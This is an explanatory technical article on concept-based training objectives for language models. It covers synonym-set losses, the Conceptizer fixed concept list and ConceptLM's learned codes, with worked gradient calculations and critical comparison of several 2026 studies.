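# Concept-based training objectives for neural networks: agreement with human judgement, robustness, cost and interpretability

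## What is a concept-based training objective?

A concept-based training objective gives a neural network credit for correctly predicting a meaning, or a property that people can name, whereas ordinary training gives credit only for one exact word or class label. Researchers have tried such objectives in language models and image classifiers, often hoping to bring the networks closer to human judgement. Some of their papers call this "alignment", which here means agreement with people about meaning or similarity, not whether a system pursues safe goals.

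*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example "this sticker can be placed here", where "attached", "positioned" or "put" would work just as well as "placed". Ordinary training compares the model's prediction only with the word in the text, so "placed" counts as correct and "attached" counts as an error, just as "eaten" would.

### Networks, losses and tokens

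A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. To train it, a program runs it on an example and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Choosing a training objective means choosing how to calculate the loss.

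A language model is a network that predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Next-token prediction, the standard objective, sets the loss to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and about 1.14 when p is 0.32.

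The 0.32 comes from *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), which reports that after the words "practice the following sun" a base model gave "protection" and "safety" a probability of 32% each. The text had "safety". *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015) gives the gradient for each option's raw score as p − q, where p is the model's probability for that option and q is 1 for the observed option and 0 for all the others. Training moves scores against the gradient, so one step pushes "safety" up with a strength of 0.68 and "protection" down with a strength of 0.32. A nonsense word with a probability of 0.0001 is pushed down with a strength of only 0.0001. The good synonym is penalised far more than the nonsense word because the model gave it a higher probability.

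However, "protection" also follows "sun" in many other training texts, and over many examples the updates balance out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This is presumably how the base model came to assign 32% to each word. Next-token prediction therefore does not stop a model from learning synonyms, but it gives the model no signal that distinguishes two wordings of one meaning, such as "safety" and "protection", from two equally common continuations with different meanings.

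Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which puts the loss on a more readable scale where lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 32% would have a perplexity of about 3, the same as picking at random among three options. Researchers compute perplexity over all tokens or only over content words, which are the nouns, verbs and adjectives that concept losses apply to. The content words that Zhang and colleagues could use made up 24% of tokens on average, so a model can improve on them and still get slightly worse overall.

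Each layer between a neural network's input and output produces a long list of numbers, a vector, called the network's representation or embedding of the input. If the vectors for two sentences point in nearly the same direction, the network represents the sentences as similar. Researchers can compare this similarity with how similar people say the sentences are.

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training continues from the finished model with far less data. Zhang and colleagues used about 2 million tokens per model and needed half an hour to two hours on one graphics card. They kept the compute low by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix holds 16 million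 numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold 128,000 in total. In Zheng and Shani's experiments the correction starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Experiments of this kind test a small adjustment to a model that has already learned language from exact words, so they do not show what a model trained on concepts from the start would be like.

### From word classes to concept sets

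Grouping words is much older than today's language models. In *Class-based n-gram models of natural language*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) sorted words into classes by how often they occurred together. A class-based model gives a probability to the next class and to each word within that class, then multiplies the two. This helps when data are scarce, because a word pair that never occurred in the training text can still get a sensible probability from its classes. But the classes were based on co-occurrence statistics, so some were grammatical and others semantic. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit the same slots in a sentence but have different meanings.

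Label smoothing addresses the problem by changing the target. The usual target gives the correct label a probability of 1. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* took a tenth of that and spread it evenly over all 1,000 image classes, which cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The aim was to keep the network from becoming overconfident, and the method took no account of what the labels mean. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) points out that every wrong class therefore gets the same small share, however similar it is to the right one. If a tenth of the target were spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "attached" and "eaten" would each receive one millionth.

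*SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) added word meaning to the training loss of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. SenseBERT learns to predict both the missing word and its "supersense", one of 45 broad categories in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses. A word such as "bass" may be a food, an animal, an artifact or a person, and the training text has no labels showing which is meant, so the loss rewards the total probability the model gives to all the categories WordNet allows for the word. Over many sentences, the model should still learn the right category, because "bass", "chocolate" and "pickle" can all precede "is delicious" and the one category they share is food. The larger SenseBERT scored 72.14 on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, 2.5 points above the larger BERT. Later concept losses also pool probability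 over a set of acceptable answers. However, SenseBERT's sets did not depend on the surrounding sentence, and 45 categories are too coarse to single out the words that could replace "placed".

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) argued that the usual way of scoring language models on multiple-choice questions can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Asked what a human should use to submerge himself in water, a model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not among the options. Different wordings of one concept share a fixed amount of probability, so the listed answer, "whirlpool bath", can score lower than "puddle". Without changing training, the paper divided each option's probability by its probability without the question, so that options were not penalised for rare phrasing. On the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA,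 a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to bound how often competition between synonyms could change a model's answer. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the answer would not change. When they listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers of models trained to follow instructions. Yet listing the options lowered accuracy for some models trained only on next-token prediction. Removing competition between synonyms therefore does not necessarily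 make a model better, and each concept loss has to be tested to find out whether it does.

Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, extended the argument beyond synonyms. The words "snow", "blizzard" and "weather" all express one idea in "I can't get home for the holidays because of the ...", but only "snow" fits "I love eating ... cones". Concepts depend on context, so a fixed dictionary cannot supply them. They sketched a way to train on concepts but did not build it. Instead, they built concept-BERT, which takes BERT's top 100 completions for a sentence and its paraphrases, clusters them by their representations and ranks the clusters, all without further training. Crowdworkers rated the completions for 100 sentences. The top cluster scored 95% on average, against 84% for BERT's single top word. The clusters were not clean (one held "temperature"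 beside "blizzard"), and they called the work a proof of concept, which seems right given that it covered 100 sentences and one small model.

### Four things that go by the same name

Since then "concept" has come to cover several kinds of training signal, and results for one do not carry over to another.

- A loss over sets of words gives credit for any word that would keep the sentence's meaning. For the sticker sentence the set includes "placed", "attached", "put" and "installed".
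- Prediction of learned codes rewards a network for predicting units that a network has itself worked out from data. ConceptLM, as Zheng and Shani describe it, learns a code for each run of four tokens and uses the predicted code to guide the next tokens.
- Training on human similarity judgements adjusts representations until their similarities match the ones people report. If people shown a cat, a dog and a lorry pick the lorry as the odd one out, the loss falls when the network's vectors for cat and dog lie closest together.
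- Supervision with labelled concepts trains a network to predict properties that people have marked in the data. A bird classifier might have to output wing colour and beak shape before it names the species, which would make it a concept bottleneck model.

Even the word-set studies differ on what belongs in a set. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, cover only nouns, and count "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake" and "dessert" as a broader term for it. This is a loose use of "synonym", since pie, cookies and cake are different foods. Zhang and colleagues add verbs and adjectives and choose the words from the model's own top 100 predictions at that point in the sentence. Zheng and Shani build a fixed list of 9,061 concepts and use it for every model. Chen Shani co-wrote all three studies and the 2023 paper, so this evidence still comes mostly from one circle of researchers.

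### Agreement, robustness and interpretability

Papers on concept-based training often claim three benefits together. The first is agreement with human judgement, meaning that similarities between a network's representations track the similarities people report. The second is robustness, meaning that performance holds up when the inputs change, either because new data differ from the training data (distribution shift) or because someone has altered an input to cause an error (an adversarial perturbation). The third is interpretability, meaning that a person can work out what the parts of the network represent and how they produce the answer.

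The paper by Iyer and colleagues shows how easily these can be confused. They measured perplexity, transfer between kinds of text and accuracy on seven benchmarks, and concluded that concept supervision "better aligns LLMs with human semantic abstractions", but none of those measurements compares the model's similarities with people's. "Robustness" also has more than one meaning. Iyer and colleagues assess it by perplexity on text from another source, while Shani and colleagues infer it from how little concept-BERT's accuracy dropped as its completions diverged further from BERT's.

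Agreement with human judgement does not make a network interpretable. Applying the same rotation to all of its representation vectors preserves the angles between them, so the agreement score does not change. But a coordinate that used to track "is an animal" becomes an uninterpretable mixture of hundreds of things. Agreement does not make a network robust either, because a correlation with human ratings is an average over ordinary examples, and attackers search for exceptions.

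Robustness also doesn't guarantee interpretability or agreement with human judgement. A network that gave the same answer to every input would be perfectly stable, but its similarities would not match anyone's. A spam filter that relies on the sender's address gives the same result when the message is reworded, yet it may have no representation of what the message means. Stability is also a property of outputs, so it doesn't show how the network produces them.

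An interpretable model can still lack robustness and disagree with human judgement. For example, an image classifier might label a picture "wolf" whenever there is snow in the background. This rule is easy to understand, but it fails for a wolf photographed on grass, and it groups pictures by whether they contain snow, while people would group them by animal.

In *From Found to Designed*, a position paper that maps concept-aware methods for language models, Shani (2026) credits changes to the training objective with improving robustness and agreement with human judgement, drawing on studies by Iyer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Shani concedes that these changes leave the network opaque. Architectures with explicit concept units, by contrast, let a person find and edit a concept, but they require more invasive changes to the model.

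## How does a concept loss change what a language model is rewarded for?

The three 2026 studies of word-set losses keep the model's usual output, one probability per token, and change only how they calculate the loss. They differ in how they decide which words count as synonyms and in how they combine the synonyms' probabilities into one number. The method of combining matters because two losses that reward the same list of words can push the same word's probability in opposite directions.

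### Averaging over a noun's synonyms

Iyer and colleagues published the earliest of the three papers in January 2026. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific preprints and New York Times abstracts. All the text came from after the model's release in April 2024, so none of it could have been in the pre-training data. Each training set had about 8,000 sentences.

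The researchers collected either synonyms or hypernyms (broader terms) for every noun. One method looked the noun up in WordNet, regardless of the sentence. The other gave the sentence and the noun to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, and asked for synonyms or hypernyms that fit the context. The paper describes no further step to remove bad suggestions.

Their loss averages the log-probabilities of the n words in the set:

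averaged loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. It also allows for synonyms of several tokens, in which case the training program replaces all the noun's tokens with the synonym's.

Iyer and colleagues also tested data augmentation, which keeps next-token prediction but changes the training text. If four nouns are acceptable in a sentence, the sentence goes into the training set four times, once with each noun. They repeated the original sentence for the ordinary models they compared against, so every model saw the same amount of text.

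Zheng and Shani point out that when every word is a single token, data augmentation averages to the same value as the concept loss, since each copy of the sentence contributes one −log p. But with hypernyms from the prompted model, perplexity on held-out YouTube comments was 333 for the concept loss and 92 for data augmentation, so the two set-ups must differ in something besides the formula. The tables also list the same perplexity on those comments, to four decimal places, for the WordNet and prompted versions of the hypernym loss. Two different sets of targets should not produce identical results, so it is hard to tell from this paper which source of synonyms is better.

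### Summing over words the model proposes

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) took the synonyms from a model's own predictions in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, the March version of a paper they later revised and retitled *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. At each content word that formed a single token, they took Llama 3.1 8B's 200 most probable tokens. They then used the instruction-following version of the same model to select those that could replace the original word without changing the meaning.

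In the revised version, each of nine models supplies its own candidates. The models come from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Falcon 3 families, in three sizes each. Zhang and colleagues take a model's top 100 predictions and discard word fragments and repeats of the original word, which leaves 91 to 95 candidates on average. They then compare two ways of filtering them:

- The embedding method keeps a candidate if the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the candidate and the original word is at least 0.75. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method keeps at most 10 synonyms per word.
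- The prompting method gives the text, the word and the candidates to an instruction-following model, which returns a list of synonyms of at most 20 tokens.

The embedding method found at least one synonym for 84% to 97% of content words on C4, a collection of web text, and an average of 6 to 8 per word. However, words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, so two words with a high cosine similarity are not always interchangeable.

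Prompting can use the sentence to rule such words out, but it needs a model that follows instructions well. Llama 3.1 8B found synonyms for 95% of content words, while Falcon 3 1B returned an empty list for about two thirds of them. Comparing a small model with a large one under this method therefore partly means comparing their training data.

Unlike WordNet, both methods exclude good synonyms that the model ranks 101st or lower, so training can only reinforce alternatives to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

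The loss adds up the probabilities in the concept set, which includes the observed word, and takes the logarithm afterwards:

summed loss = −log(p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ)

Zhang and colleagues mix this with ordinary training:

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × summed loss

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, which is pure next-token prediction, to 1, where the concept loss replaces next-token prediction at the content words. The tested values were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The concept loss is set to zero at positions where the concept set already has more than 60% of the probability, so that it does not dominate next-token prediction. This happened less than 1% of the time in the March experiments.

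### One training step for three synonyms

The position of the logarithm determines which synonyms gain probability. Suppose that after "this sticker can be", a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "placed", 0.10 to "put" and 0.05 to "attached", leaving 0.65 for the rest of the vocabulary. The next word in the text is "placed", and the concept set contains all three words.

A model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The push on a word (Zheng and Shani's term) is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's logit, so training raises the word's score when the push is positive.

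For next-token prediction, the push on "placed" is 1 − 0.20 = +0.80. The push on every other word is −p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so it is −0.10 for "put" and −0.05 for "attached".

The averaged loss is the mean of three next-token losses, one for each synonym, so its push on each synonym is the mean of their pushes. Each synonym is the correct answer in one of the three losses and a wrong answer in the other two, so the mean push on it is 1/3 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This is +0.13 for "placed", +0.23 for "put" and +0.28 for "attached".

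The summed loss depends only on the total probability of the set, P = 0.35. Raising one logit slightly raises that word's probability and lowers all the others in proportion. For a word in the set with probability p, the net effect is that P grows at a rate of p × (1 − P). Because the loss is −log P, dividing this by P gives the push:

push = p × (1 − P) / P = p/P − p

For "placed" this is 0.20/0.35 − 0.20 = +0.37. The same calculation gives +0.19 for "put" and +0.09 for "attached".

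| Word | Probability | Next-token push | Summed push | Averaged push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| placed (observed) | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.37 | +0.13 |
| put | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| attached | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.28 |

The three losses differ only in how they divide the gain among the synonyms. The three pushes in each column add up to 0.65 before rounding. A word outside the set gets a push of −p under all three losses, so a concept loss penalizes "eaten" no more than next-token prediction does.

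The summed loss divides its push among the three words in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, the same ratio as their initial probabilities. Because the most likely word gets the largest push, each step slightly strengthens the model's existing preferences. The loss would be zero if "placed" had all the probability, and also if the three words shared it equally.

The averaged loss pushes the synonyms toward equal probability. It pushes hardest on the least likely word and stops only when each of the three has a probability of exactly one third. People do not use synonyms equally often, but a model trained to convergence on this loss would write "attached" as often as "placed" wherever the two are interchangeable.

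Neither concept loss depends on which of the three words the text contained. If the sentence had said "attached", the last two columns would not change. Only the next-token part of the training reflects how often people choose each word, which is a good reason to combine it with a concept loss.

Mixing the two losses can still leave synonyms penalised, however. Under Zhang and colleagues' total loss, a synonym that is not in the text gets a push of p × (λ/P − 1), where p is the synonym's probability and P is the total probability of the set. The push is positive only when λ is larger than P. For "put", it is −0.03 with λ = 0.25 and +0.04 with λ = 0.5. At a low λ, the concept loss may therefore only soften the penalty on synonyms where the model already gives the set a good share of the probability.

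The averaged loss is also much more sensitive than the summed loss to mistakes in the concept set. Suppose the filter wrongly lets in "removed", which has a probability of 0.0001. The summed loss gives it a push of only about +0.0002. The averaged loss now has a target of 0.25 for each of the four words, so "removed" gets a push of about +0.25, the largest of the four. The averaged loss therefore needs clean sets, but Iyer and colleagues used it with unfiltered ones. The summed loss gives little push to any word with a low probability, so wrong words have little effect, but good synonyms that the model rates as unlikely also gain little.

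Iyer and colleagues compare how an ordinary model and their concept-trained models continue "This word has appeared in 53". The ordinary model's five most likely continuations were all variants of "articles", while the concept-trained models spread the probability over "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases". The researchers interpret this as a sign of broader conceptual understanding. But replacing "articles" with "episodes" would change what the sentence claims, and a loss that evens out probabilities over loosely filtered sets of words could produce the same spread without any better grasp of meaning.

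Zhang and colleagues therefore added two controls in the revised version. The first, weighted next-token training, multiplies the ordinary loss on content words by a fixed number. With a weight of 5, the pushes in the example become +4.00, −0.50 and −0.25, so training concentrates on content words but penalises their synonyms more heavily. If this control did as well as concept training, the synonyms would not be the cause of the gain. The second, the randomised-synonym control, keeps the concept loss but replaces the synonyms with unrelated words, to test whether spreading probability over several words helps regardless of what they mean.

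### A fixed list of 9,061 concepts

Zhang and colleagues build a new concept set for every occurrence of a word, and they don't link the set for "safety" in one sentence to the set for "protection" in another. Zheng and Shani's Conceptizer, from October 2026, links such sets through a fixed list.

The data consists of up to 25 occurrences of each content word in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for a total of 2.33 million occurrences. Synonyms came from three sources. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was given the sentence, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and WordNet were given only the word and its part of speech, so their synonyms covered all of the word's senses.

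A fourth system, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, judged the candidates. It received them with the sentence, kept those that could replace the original word there, and could add up to two of its own. Zheng and Shani ran it three times per occurrence and accepted any word it kept at least once. For "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", it kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43 candidates and rejected "security". About a fifth of occurrences ended up without synonyms, mostly names, codes and specialised terms such as "insulin".

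To turn these lists into concepts, Zheng and Shani used 88,367 occurrences of 5,939 frequent words and grouped them in two stages, both by word overlap:

1. They sorted the synonym lists of a single word into senses. Their measure was the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two lists. The threshold was 0.15, which is lenient, since two lists of five words that share a single word score 0.2.
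2. They merged senses of different words if these shared at least two words and had a Jaccard similarity of at least one third. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both lists.

Concept 1450, which covers "safety" in the sun example, merges the 44 words for one sense of "bulwark" with the 53 words for one sense of "defence". The two sets share 25 of their 72 distinct words, a similarity of 0.35, which is just above the threshold. "Safety" is in the concept because the judge had accepted it as a replacement for "defence" in three sentences, while "moat" was included because of one sentence. The concept also contains "fortress" and "bunker". Its words are loosely related to protection, but many of them could not replace "safety" in any ordinary sentence. Half of the 9,061 concepts have 20 words or more, and the largest has 169.

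A word can belong to many concepts. "Safety" is in 9, "protection" in 22 and "care" in 45. Some of these links result only from spelling. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a word into pieces, Conceptizer links the first piece to that word's concepts. "Care" is in 12 of its 45 concepts only because words such as "careening" and "carefree" begin with the same token. Zheng and Shani also report words being matched to concepts in the wrong sense. For Falcon 3, the "light" in "light water reactor" counts towards a concept about illumination, although "light water" means ordinary water.

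Training then works with two probability distributions at each chosen position. One is the model's usual distribution over tokens. To get the other, Conceptizer splits each token's probability evenly over its concepts and adds up the amounts for every concept. The concept loss compares this second distribution with a target distribution q:

concept loss = −Σ q(c) × log p(c), summed over all concepts c

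It is lowest when the model's concept distribution equals the target. The full objective has three parts:

total loss = next-token loss + 0.6 × concept loss + 0.5 × retention loss

The retention loss measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It applies at every position without a concept target. Just 0.15% to 0.24% of positions have a concept target, because Conceptizer has synonym lists for only a small part of the text and requires both the observed word and at least one synonym to be single tokens.

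An average training step for Llama contains 3,865 positions, of which about 6 have a concept target. Zheng and Shani average each loss over its own positions, so the concept loss at one of those 6 has about 400 times the weight of the next-token loss at a single position. Conceptizer therefore trains the model very strongly on a few common words and keeps it from changing much everywhere else.

### "Safety" and "protection" in Conceptizer

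To build the target for the sun example, Conceptizer weights each synonym by how often the judge accepts it. A candidate that came up n times across the collected sentences with "safety", and that the judge kept k times, gets a weight of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The judge kept "protection" in all 25 sentences, so its weight is 26/27, or 0.96. "Prevention" gets 0.63 and "care" gets 0.11. The observed word, here "safety", always gets 1. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.70 gives shares of 37% for "safety", 36% for "protection", 23% for "prevention" and 4% for "care".

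Conceptizer then picks the concept that contains "safety" and the most synonyms from this sentence. Concepts 1450 and 2628 tie, so it uses the lower-numbered one. Such ties occur in about a third of Llama's targets. Concept 1450 receives all of "safety"'s share, which is 37 percentage points. For each synonym in concept 1450, Conceptizer assigns half of the synonym's share to that concept and divides the other half evenly among all the concepts that contain the synonym, including 1450. "Protection" adds 18.7 points and "prevention" adds 13.0, while "care" adds nothing because it is not in concept 1450. These shares bring the target for concept 1450 to 68.7%.

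Before any training, the smallest Llama model gives concept 1450 a probability of only 5.23%. This is mostly because of how Conceptizer divides probability, rather than a serious failure to capture the meaning. The model already puts 32.1% on each of two good answers, "safety" and "protection". But Conceptizer splits the probability of "safety" over 9 concepts and that of "protection" over 22, so they add only 3.6 and 1.5 points to concept 1450.

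The target is 13.1 times the model's figure. Zheng and Shani average such ratios over all of a token's concepts and call the result the token's pull. The push on the token's logit is p × (pull − 1), so the logit rises when the pull is above 1. "Safety" has a pull of 1.58 and a push of +0.19. "Protection" has a pull of only 1.06 and a push of +0.02, because most of its 22 concepts have little to do with this sentence.

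The formulas from the sticker example show what the other losses would do with the same four words and the same starting probabilities.

| Word | Base model | Next-token push | Summed push | Averaged push | Conceptizer's concept push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety (observed) | 32.1% | +0.68 | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| protection | 32.1% | −0.32 | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| prevention | 1.24% | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
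| care | 0.97% | −0.01 | +0.005 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The averaged loss would lower the probabilities of the two best answers, because both are already above a quarter, and raise those of the two doubtful ones. The summed loss would treat "safety" and "protection" alike. However, the four words have a combined probability of 66%, so Zhang and colleagues' 60% cut-off would switch the summed loss off here, leaving only next-token prediction at whatever weight it has. Conceptizer does stop "protection" from falling, since its small positive push counts about 400 times as much as the −0.32 from next-token prediction. But it pushes "safety" up almost ten times as strongly as "protection", although the model gave them equal probability, because the two words belong to different numbers of concepts. That number has nothing to do with how well a word fits the sentence.

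Conceptizer also rewards words that the judge rejected. "Security" belongs to concept 1450, so its logit rises, as do the logits of "fortress" and "bunker". The upward push is tiny, +0.0004 for "security" and far less for the other two, because the push on a word's logit is proportional to the word's current probability. "Habits", a plausible continuation with a different meaning, gets a push of −0.02.

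The model cannot reach the target of 68.7%. Every token in concept 1450 also belongs to at least one other concept, so no distribution over tokens can give concept 1450 more than 50%. Reaching 50% would require putting all the probability on "safeg", a word fragment that is in the list because the judge once accepted the misspelling "safeguat". Putting it all on "safety" would yield 11%. According to Zheng and Shani, 58% of Llama's targets give their main concept a probability that the model cannot reach. Training can still move the model towards such a target, but the remaining loss is a poor measure of how well it has learned the meaning.

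After 50,000 steps, the smallest Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 42.11% at this position, compared with 38.55% for the same model after next-token training. The probability of "care" was 1.85%, compared with 1.03%, and that of "safety" was 25.54%, compared with 34.02%. The word in the text, which received the largest push at the start, ended below its original 32.1%. Each passage appears only once in training, so these figures mostly reflect training on other sentences. That would also explain why next-token training raised "protection" above its original 32.1%.

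In this case, the concept loss did not raise the combined probability of the four words, which was 71.4% with Conceptizer and 75.8% with next-token training. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the combined probability was higher with Conceptizer (75.7% compared with 67.4%), but in the smallest Falcon 3 model it was much lower (47.4% compared with 76.6%). Zheng and Shani note that this position comes from the training data, not from a test.

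They also measured the total probability of the synonyms, excluding the observed word, on text that the models had not trained on. In all nine models, this probability was higher with Conceptizer than with next-token training. For the smallest Llama model, the geometric mean, which reflects a typical position, was 0.46% with Conceptizer and 0.22% with next-token training. These values are far below those in the sun example, where the next word is unusually easy to predict.

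Part of this rise does not depend on rewarding synonyms. Conceptizer with randomised synonyms reached 0.31%, and next-token training with extra weight on the same observed words reached 0.30%. True synonyms account for the rest, although the same judge chose the synonyms for both training and the test.

### Are the earlier losses special cases?

Zheng and Shani describe next-token prediction and both earlier concept losses as special cases of their own loss. Their formula does not specify which concepts exist, which tokens belong to each concept, or how the target divides its probability. Particular choices of these turn it into each of the other losses.

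- **Next-token prediction** results if every token is a concept of its own and the whole target goes to the observed token.
- **The averaged loss** keeps these one-token concepts and divides the target equally among the synonyms.
- **The summed loss** puts all the synonyms into a single concept, which contains nothing else, and gives it the whole target.

The algebra is correct and explains why the losses behave differently. The target fixes each synonym's probability separately when every token has its own concept, but fixes only their total probability when they share one concept, so the split among them depends on the model. Conceptizer lies in between because its tokens share some concepts and not others.

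The claim covers only the formula of the concept loss, not Iyer and colleagues' treatment of multi-token synonyms or the weight λ and 60% cut-off that Zhang and colleagues use. The summed loss also needs a new concept for each sentence, because the synonyms change with the context. The fixed list of 9,061 concepts, which distinguishes Conceptizer in practice, cannot provide these.

A more general loss is not necessarily better. Zheng and Shani compared Conceptizer with the untrained model, next-token training, randomised synonyms and, for the smallest model of each family, extra weight on the observed words. They did not train a model with either of the earlier concept losses on the same data, so their experiments do not show whether the fixed list and its more complicated targets improve on adding up the probabilities of a few synonyms.

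## What changes when the concepts are learned codes instead of sets of words?

Word-set losses need lists of interchangeable words. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConceptLM, which instead learns its own units, vectors called codes. The model predicts both these codes and the next token. Training favours codes that help with prediction, but people may not recognise any of them as concepts.

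### From four tokens to a set of codes

ConceptLM adds four steps to an ordinary language model:

1. ConceptLM averages the representations, or hidden states, of four neighbouring tokens, which gives one pooled vector per chunk of text.
2. It cuts the pooled vector into segments and matches each segment to the closest entry in a codebook, a short list of vectors that the model learns. This is vector quantisation, which means replacing a vector with the nearest one from a limited list. Every segment has its own codebook, with 64 codes in the main experiments. The match serves only to train the codebook.
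3. Two extra layers, the concept module, take the pooled vectors of the chunks so far and give every code a weight for the next chunk. The weighted sum of the codes is the predicted concept.
4. ConceptLM adds the predicted concept to the hidden states from which the remaining layers predict the next four tokens.

If each word in "this sticker can be placed here" is one token, the first chunk is "this sticker can be" and "placed" starts the second. Adding "and" at the front pushes "be" into the second chunk, so chunk boundaries don't follow phrase boundaries. "Placed here" and "attached here" share codes only if their pooled vectors happen to be close. In the main GPT-2 versions, the concept module comes before the first layer, so it averages input vectors before any layer has adjusted them to their context.

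There are also so many possible combinations of codes that different wordings don't have to share one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens. Twelve codebooks of 64 codes each, the set-up for a model with 12 attention heads, allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, so every string could have its own combination.

### What each part of the loss trains

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, scaled the method up in September 2026. They write the joint loss as:

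total loss = next-token loss + α × next-concept loss + β × codebook loss

ConceptLM uses the same three terms with equal weights.

- **The next-token loss** is the usual −log p. It trains the whole model, including the concept module, because the later layers use the predicted concept.
- **The next-concept loss** is the squared distance between the predicted concept and the pooled vector of the chunk that actually follows. It trains the concept module and the layers before it. NCP-ArchPreview treats the target as fixed, since the model could otherwise lower this loss by making all its pooled vectors alike.
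- **The codebook loss** is the squared distance between each segment and its nearest code. In NCP-ArchPreview it moves only the codes.

Suppose a segment has two numbers, (0.9, 0.2), and its codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The nearest code is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.05, and the codebook loss pulls this code towards the segment. If the concept module gives the three codes weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted segment is (0.7, 0.2), at a squared distance of 0.04. This blend therefore scores better than putting all the weight on the nearest code. The target is the pooled vector, rather than a choice from a vocabulary as the name "next-concept prediction" suggests, and the codes only limit which vectors the module can produce.

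Liu and colleagues tested the losses separately on a model with 160 million weights, trained on 30 billion tokens. The model with the concept module averaged 39.6% on nine tasks when trained with only the next-token loss, 39.5% when the next-concept loss was added, and 40.3% when the codebook loss was added as well. Replacing the concept module with two ordinary layers gave 40.1%. These differences are small enough that they could be noise.

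Codebook size hardly mattered either. With 8 codes per codebook instead of 64, accuracy was 40.0%. Longer chunks need less computation but did not improve accuracy, which was 40.7% with chunks of two tokens and 39.8% with chunks of sixteen.

### Gains and equal-compute comparisons

The table gives average accuracy on each experiment's own benchmarks, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Training tokens | Result | Baseline |
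|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptLM on GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 8 billion | 45.1% | 43.5% with two more ordinary layers |
| ConceptLM on Pythia, 410 million | 300 billion | 48.3% | 47.5% for the original Pythia |
| ConceptLM on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.6 billion, after normal pre-training | 47.6% | 47.2% with two more ordinary layers; 47.5% with none |
| NCP-ArchPreview, 8.9 billion | 5.73 trillion | 49.0% | 46.6% for OLMo-3-7B |

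The codes account for little of the gain on GPT-2. ContextLM, an earlier model that also predicts over chunks but has no codebook, scored 45.0%, 0.1 points below ConceptLM. On Llama, ConceptLM scored 0.1 points higher than Llama trained for longer. Liu and colleagues emphasise its 0.4-point gain over Llama with two more ordinary layers, but adding those layers had made Llama slightly worse.

The case that ConceptLM needs less computation is stronger. A concept layer processes one vector for every four tokens, so it needs about a quarter of the computation of an ordinary layer. Liu and colleagues estimate that ConceptLM matched the largest GPT-2 baseline with 81% as much computation. Training the Llama version took 71 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 80 hours for the version with two more ordinary layers.

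NCP-ArchPreview puts an eight-layer concept module in the middle of OLMo-3-7B, a 32-layer open model. It reached OLMo's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens. However, it has about a quarter more layers and uses about 6% more computation per token. It also has extra residual connections, which carry the outputs of earlier layers forward and are unrelated to concepts. After a second training stage of 100 billion tokens, its average lead over OLMo shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and it fell 0.65 points behind on code.

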